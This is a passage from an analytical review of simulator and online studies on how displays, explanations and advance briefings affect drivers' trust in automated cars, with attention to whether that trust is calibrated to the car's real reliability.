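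Takeovers improved in both experiments, but stated trust fell with Helldin's bars and rose with Beller's symbol. One possible reason is that drivers could always see Helldin's bars and so were constantly reminded of the car's limits, whereas Beller's symbol appeared only in uncertain situations. A driver who has learned to expect the symbol can reasonably relax when it is absent. Trust would then be higher in ordinary driving and lower in uncertain situations, but a single rating after the drive would combine both levels.

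Faster takeovers in real failures show only that operators do better when the car is wrong. A driver who watched the road nervously throughout would also take over quickly. Helldin's drivers spent extra time on other tasks, which suggests that they weren't just more anxious all the time. But that extra time is only an indirect measure of how often they would have interfered when the car was driving well.

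*Automation Transparency* describes a simulator study of a display that showed several levels of uncertainty as an animated heartbeat and a number. Drivers adjusted how much they looked at the road to the level shown, and their takeovers were safer. But reading the display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks, which Helldin's bars apparently did not. In a later simulator study, researchers displayed a separate uncertainty for each of several driving functions. Less experienced drivers benefited most, but in interviews drivers called the extra workload a major drawback.

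To reduce that workload, Kunze and colleagues moved the information to a light strip at the edge of the driver's vision and a vibrating seat. Colley and colleagues report that this let drivers pay more attention to the road. Vibration works well for conveying a single level of uncertainty, but conveying ten named concepts that way would be much harder.

An operator could easily mistake concept percentages for uncertainty levels because they look alike. "Close to cyclist 95%" does not mean that the planner has a 95% chance of passing the cyclist safely, so an operator who relaxed whenever the percentages were high would be basing their trust on the wrong quantity. The results for uncertainty displays are good evidence that drivers can adjust their reliance from moment to moment, but only when the display gives some indication of how likely the car is to fail.

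### Explanations from an unreliable source

In another simulator experiment, 30 drivers travelled with a small humanoid robot that told them about events on the road and asked them to take over at difficult points, such as roadworks or fog. The robot's statements were all accurate for half the drivers, while about one in three was wrong for the others. On the first drive, the robot explained what was happening and why. On the second, it gave the reason only if the driver asked.

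Drivers with the unreliable robot took 2.45 seconds to take over after a request, compared with 1.54 seconds for drivers with the reliable one. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 13 metres in the extra 0.91 seconds. The researchers suggest that drivers with the unreliable robot spent this time checking its information against the road. Yet scores on the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups, so a study that used only the questionnaire would have missed the difference in how they behaved.

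When the robot gave reasons only on request, drivers with the unreliable robot also complied with fewer takeover requests than drivers with the reliable one. When it gave full explanations, the two groups complied about equally often. The researchers conclude that the explanations kept people from developing appropriate trust, because drivers went on trusting a robot that was often wrong.

If that is right, it is a serious warning for concept displays, because their readings are also sometimes wrong. But the evidence is thin, because drivers refused only nine of the 240 requests. Everyone also had the full explanations first, so drivers with the unreliable robot had already heard its mistakes for a whole drive before they got the version in which they complied less. A request can also be sensible even if the reason given for it is wrong. If a driver ignores a sensible request to take over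 in fog because the robot misdescribed the fog, the driver is right that the robot makes mistakes but makes a worse decision by not taking over.

Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, varied both a visual display and the car's reliability. Their 239 online participants watched a simulated car drive through ten intersections, rated their trust after each one, and could press a key to take over. Only some saw boxes around the objects the car had detected. Depending on the version, the car braked late at none, two or four of the intersections, starting less than 25 metres from the stop line instead of more than 60.

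Trust followed the car's behaviour, but with a delay. In one version, the car stopped late at the sixth and tenth intersections. Average trust peaked at the fifth, dropped after the late stop at the sixth, and had partly recovered by the ninth. When failures are rare, experience alone will tend to produce this pattern, in which trust rises before a failure and falls only afterwards, so a display has to lower trust before the failure to improve on it.

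Even without a display, participants could have taken some warning from the weather. The car that braked late at four intersections drove only in fog and snow, and the one that never braked late drove only in sunshine. Only the car that braked late at two intersections had versions in both kinds of weather. Comparing the most and least reliable cars therefore can't separate people's response to reliability from their response to the weather.

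Liu and colleagues used the data to build models that predict trust and takeovers, and found two broad groups of people. The "confident" group started with more trust, lost it more slowly after a late stop, and had more trust during the recovery. The "skeptical" group showed the opposite pattern. A display that makes everyone slightly more cautious could help confident operators while causing skeptical ones to interfere when the vehicle is driving well. The average across both groups might not change.

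### Knowing about a fault in advance

*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) tested explanations given to drivers before they set off. In the second simulator experiment, 47 people supervised an automated car on a motorway while playing a game on a tablet. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway, gave a warning, and stopped at the side of the road. Some drivers had learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could disrupt the sensors and trigger such a stop, and had experienced one during practice. The others knew only that the car had a safe mode.

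The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7. In the groups without a malfunction, the ratings come from the same points in the drive.

| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after | End of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, fault explained | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.90 |
| Malfunction, fault not explained | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.96 |
| No malfunction, fault explained | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.98 |
| No malfunction, fault not explained | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.22 |

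Trust fell by 0.47 points after an unexplained malfunction but by only 0.08 after one explained in advance. Kraus et al. conclude that the explanation prevented a temporary decline in trust. The drop was significant only in the group without the explanation, but with 11 and 12 people in the two groups, this doesn't establish that the changes differed. The explanation also did not significantly reduce trust at the start, which should reassure manufacturers worried about admitting to faults.

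Stable trust after a malfunction can be a sign of good calibration. A driver who already expects the car to stop occasionally learns little from one such stop and has little reason to trust the car less, whereas a driver who thought it was nearly perfect learns a lot and should trust it less. But trust would also be stable in a driver who ignored all evidence about the car. To tell a well-calibrated driver from one who ignores evidence, Kraus et al. would have had to measure what drivers did, for instance whether those who knew about reflections watched more closely as they approached a white lorry.

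In Kraus et al.'s first experiment, with 31 people, trust ratings near the end of the drive were similar whether or not the car had malfunctioned. They averaged 5.99 among people whose car had malfunctioned and 5.72 among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The malfunctioning car had also stopped safely, and drivers might reasonably have given it credit for that. A failure without any warning would be a much harder test of whether trust matches reliability.

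A concept display gives information during the drive, so these results apply more directly to a briefing beforehand, such as an engineer warning a safety driver that the planner has no input for cyclists.

### What stated trust can show

In Colley and colleagues' 2022 study, 216 people watched the same video of a drive through a busy German city. The researchers added graphics for detected objects, predicted movements of other road users and the car's planned path, in every combination of the three. People who saw the planned path rated their trust in the car at 3.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.54 for those who did not.

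Showing the path could equally have damaged warranted trust or corrected excessive trust, and the study can't be used to distinguish between the two because the car's performance never varied. The researchers also drew the path by hand because they had no planner to produce it, so there was no planner whose reliability the participants' trust could match.

The ratings of the car's abilities are just as hard to interpret. Participants who saw predictions of what other road users would do gave the car 4.51 out of 7 for recognising pedestrians, while those who did not gave it 5.65. The researchers consider the higher ratings a sign of overtrust, and people who had little idea what the car had detected may well have assumed that it detected nearly everything. But the predictions also cluttered the view and raised mental workload from 9.9 to 12.4 on a 20-point scale, so people may have marked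 the car down because its display annoyed them. Someone would have to count the pedestrians that the software missed to find out which ratings were more accurate.

A display can also inform people without changing their trust. In a simulation study with 32 people, Colley et al. (2021) tested graphics that highlighted detected objects in the driver's view. The graphics increased situation awareness and reduced mental load but did not raise trust, so trust scores alone would not have shown either benefit.

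Kim and Park (2025), in *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance*, found that drivers reported more trust in an AI system after reading its descriptions of dangerous situations and its advice on how to respond. The 45 experienced drivers had first described the same three situations, such as a pile-up in bad weather, and suggested their own responses. The result shows that fluent, sensible answers can increase people's trust. It would be better evidence about calibration if some drivers had read bad advice and come to trust the system less.

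Studies of stated trust that assign displays at random can still show whether a display changes people's attitudes and whether people think it is worth having. These attitudes matter because drivers who find a display irritating may turn it off, and owners who distrust a reliable system may never use it. But researchers can't tell from stated trust whether people who trusted the vehicle too much became more cautious when it was likely to make a mistake.

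### Relying on a flawed planner and interfering with a sound one

Kenny and colleagues' 120-person study of CW-Net had participants rate the mistaken belief that a traffic cone had caused the car to brake, but it did not measure trust. Participants who stopped believing this might have trusted the car less, because it had reacted to nothing, or more, because they thought they finally understood it.

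The safety driver was right to become more cautious around the cyclist, because the planner was ignoring the cyclist. In terms of the worked example, this one observation counts towards the hit rate. To estimate the false-alarm rate, researchers would need to know how often low readings made drivers cautious when the planner was driving soundly.

The cyclist case also shows that operators could calibrate their trust to either the planner or the whole car. The planner failed, but the backup brakes stopped the car. Suppose a planner mishandles 10% of cyclists and the backup catches 95% of those mistakes. The car as a whole then fails with one cyclist in 200. An operator who judges the car only by whether it stops will trust it much more than one who watches the planner's concepts, though both have accurate information. Someone deciding whether to keep a foot over the brake mainly needs the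 whole car's failure rate, while an engineer deciding whether the planner is ready needs the planner's.

The false-alarm rate also gives all needless interventions equal weight. A display that led to ten unnecessary touches of the brake could be safer than one that led to a single wrong press of the accelerator.
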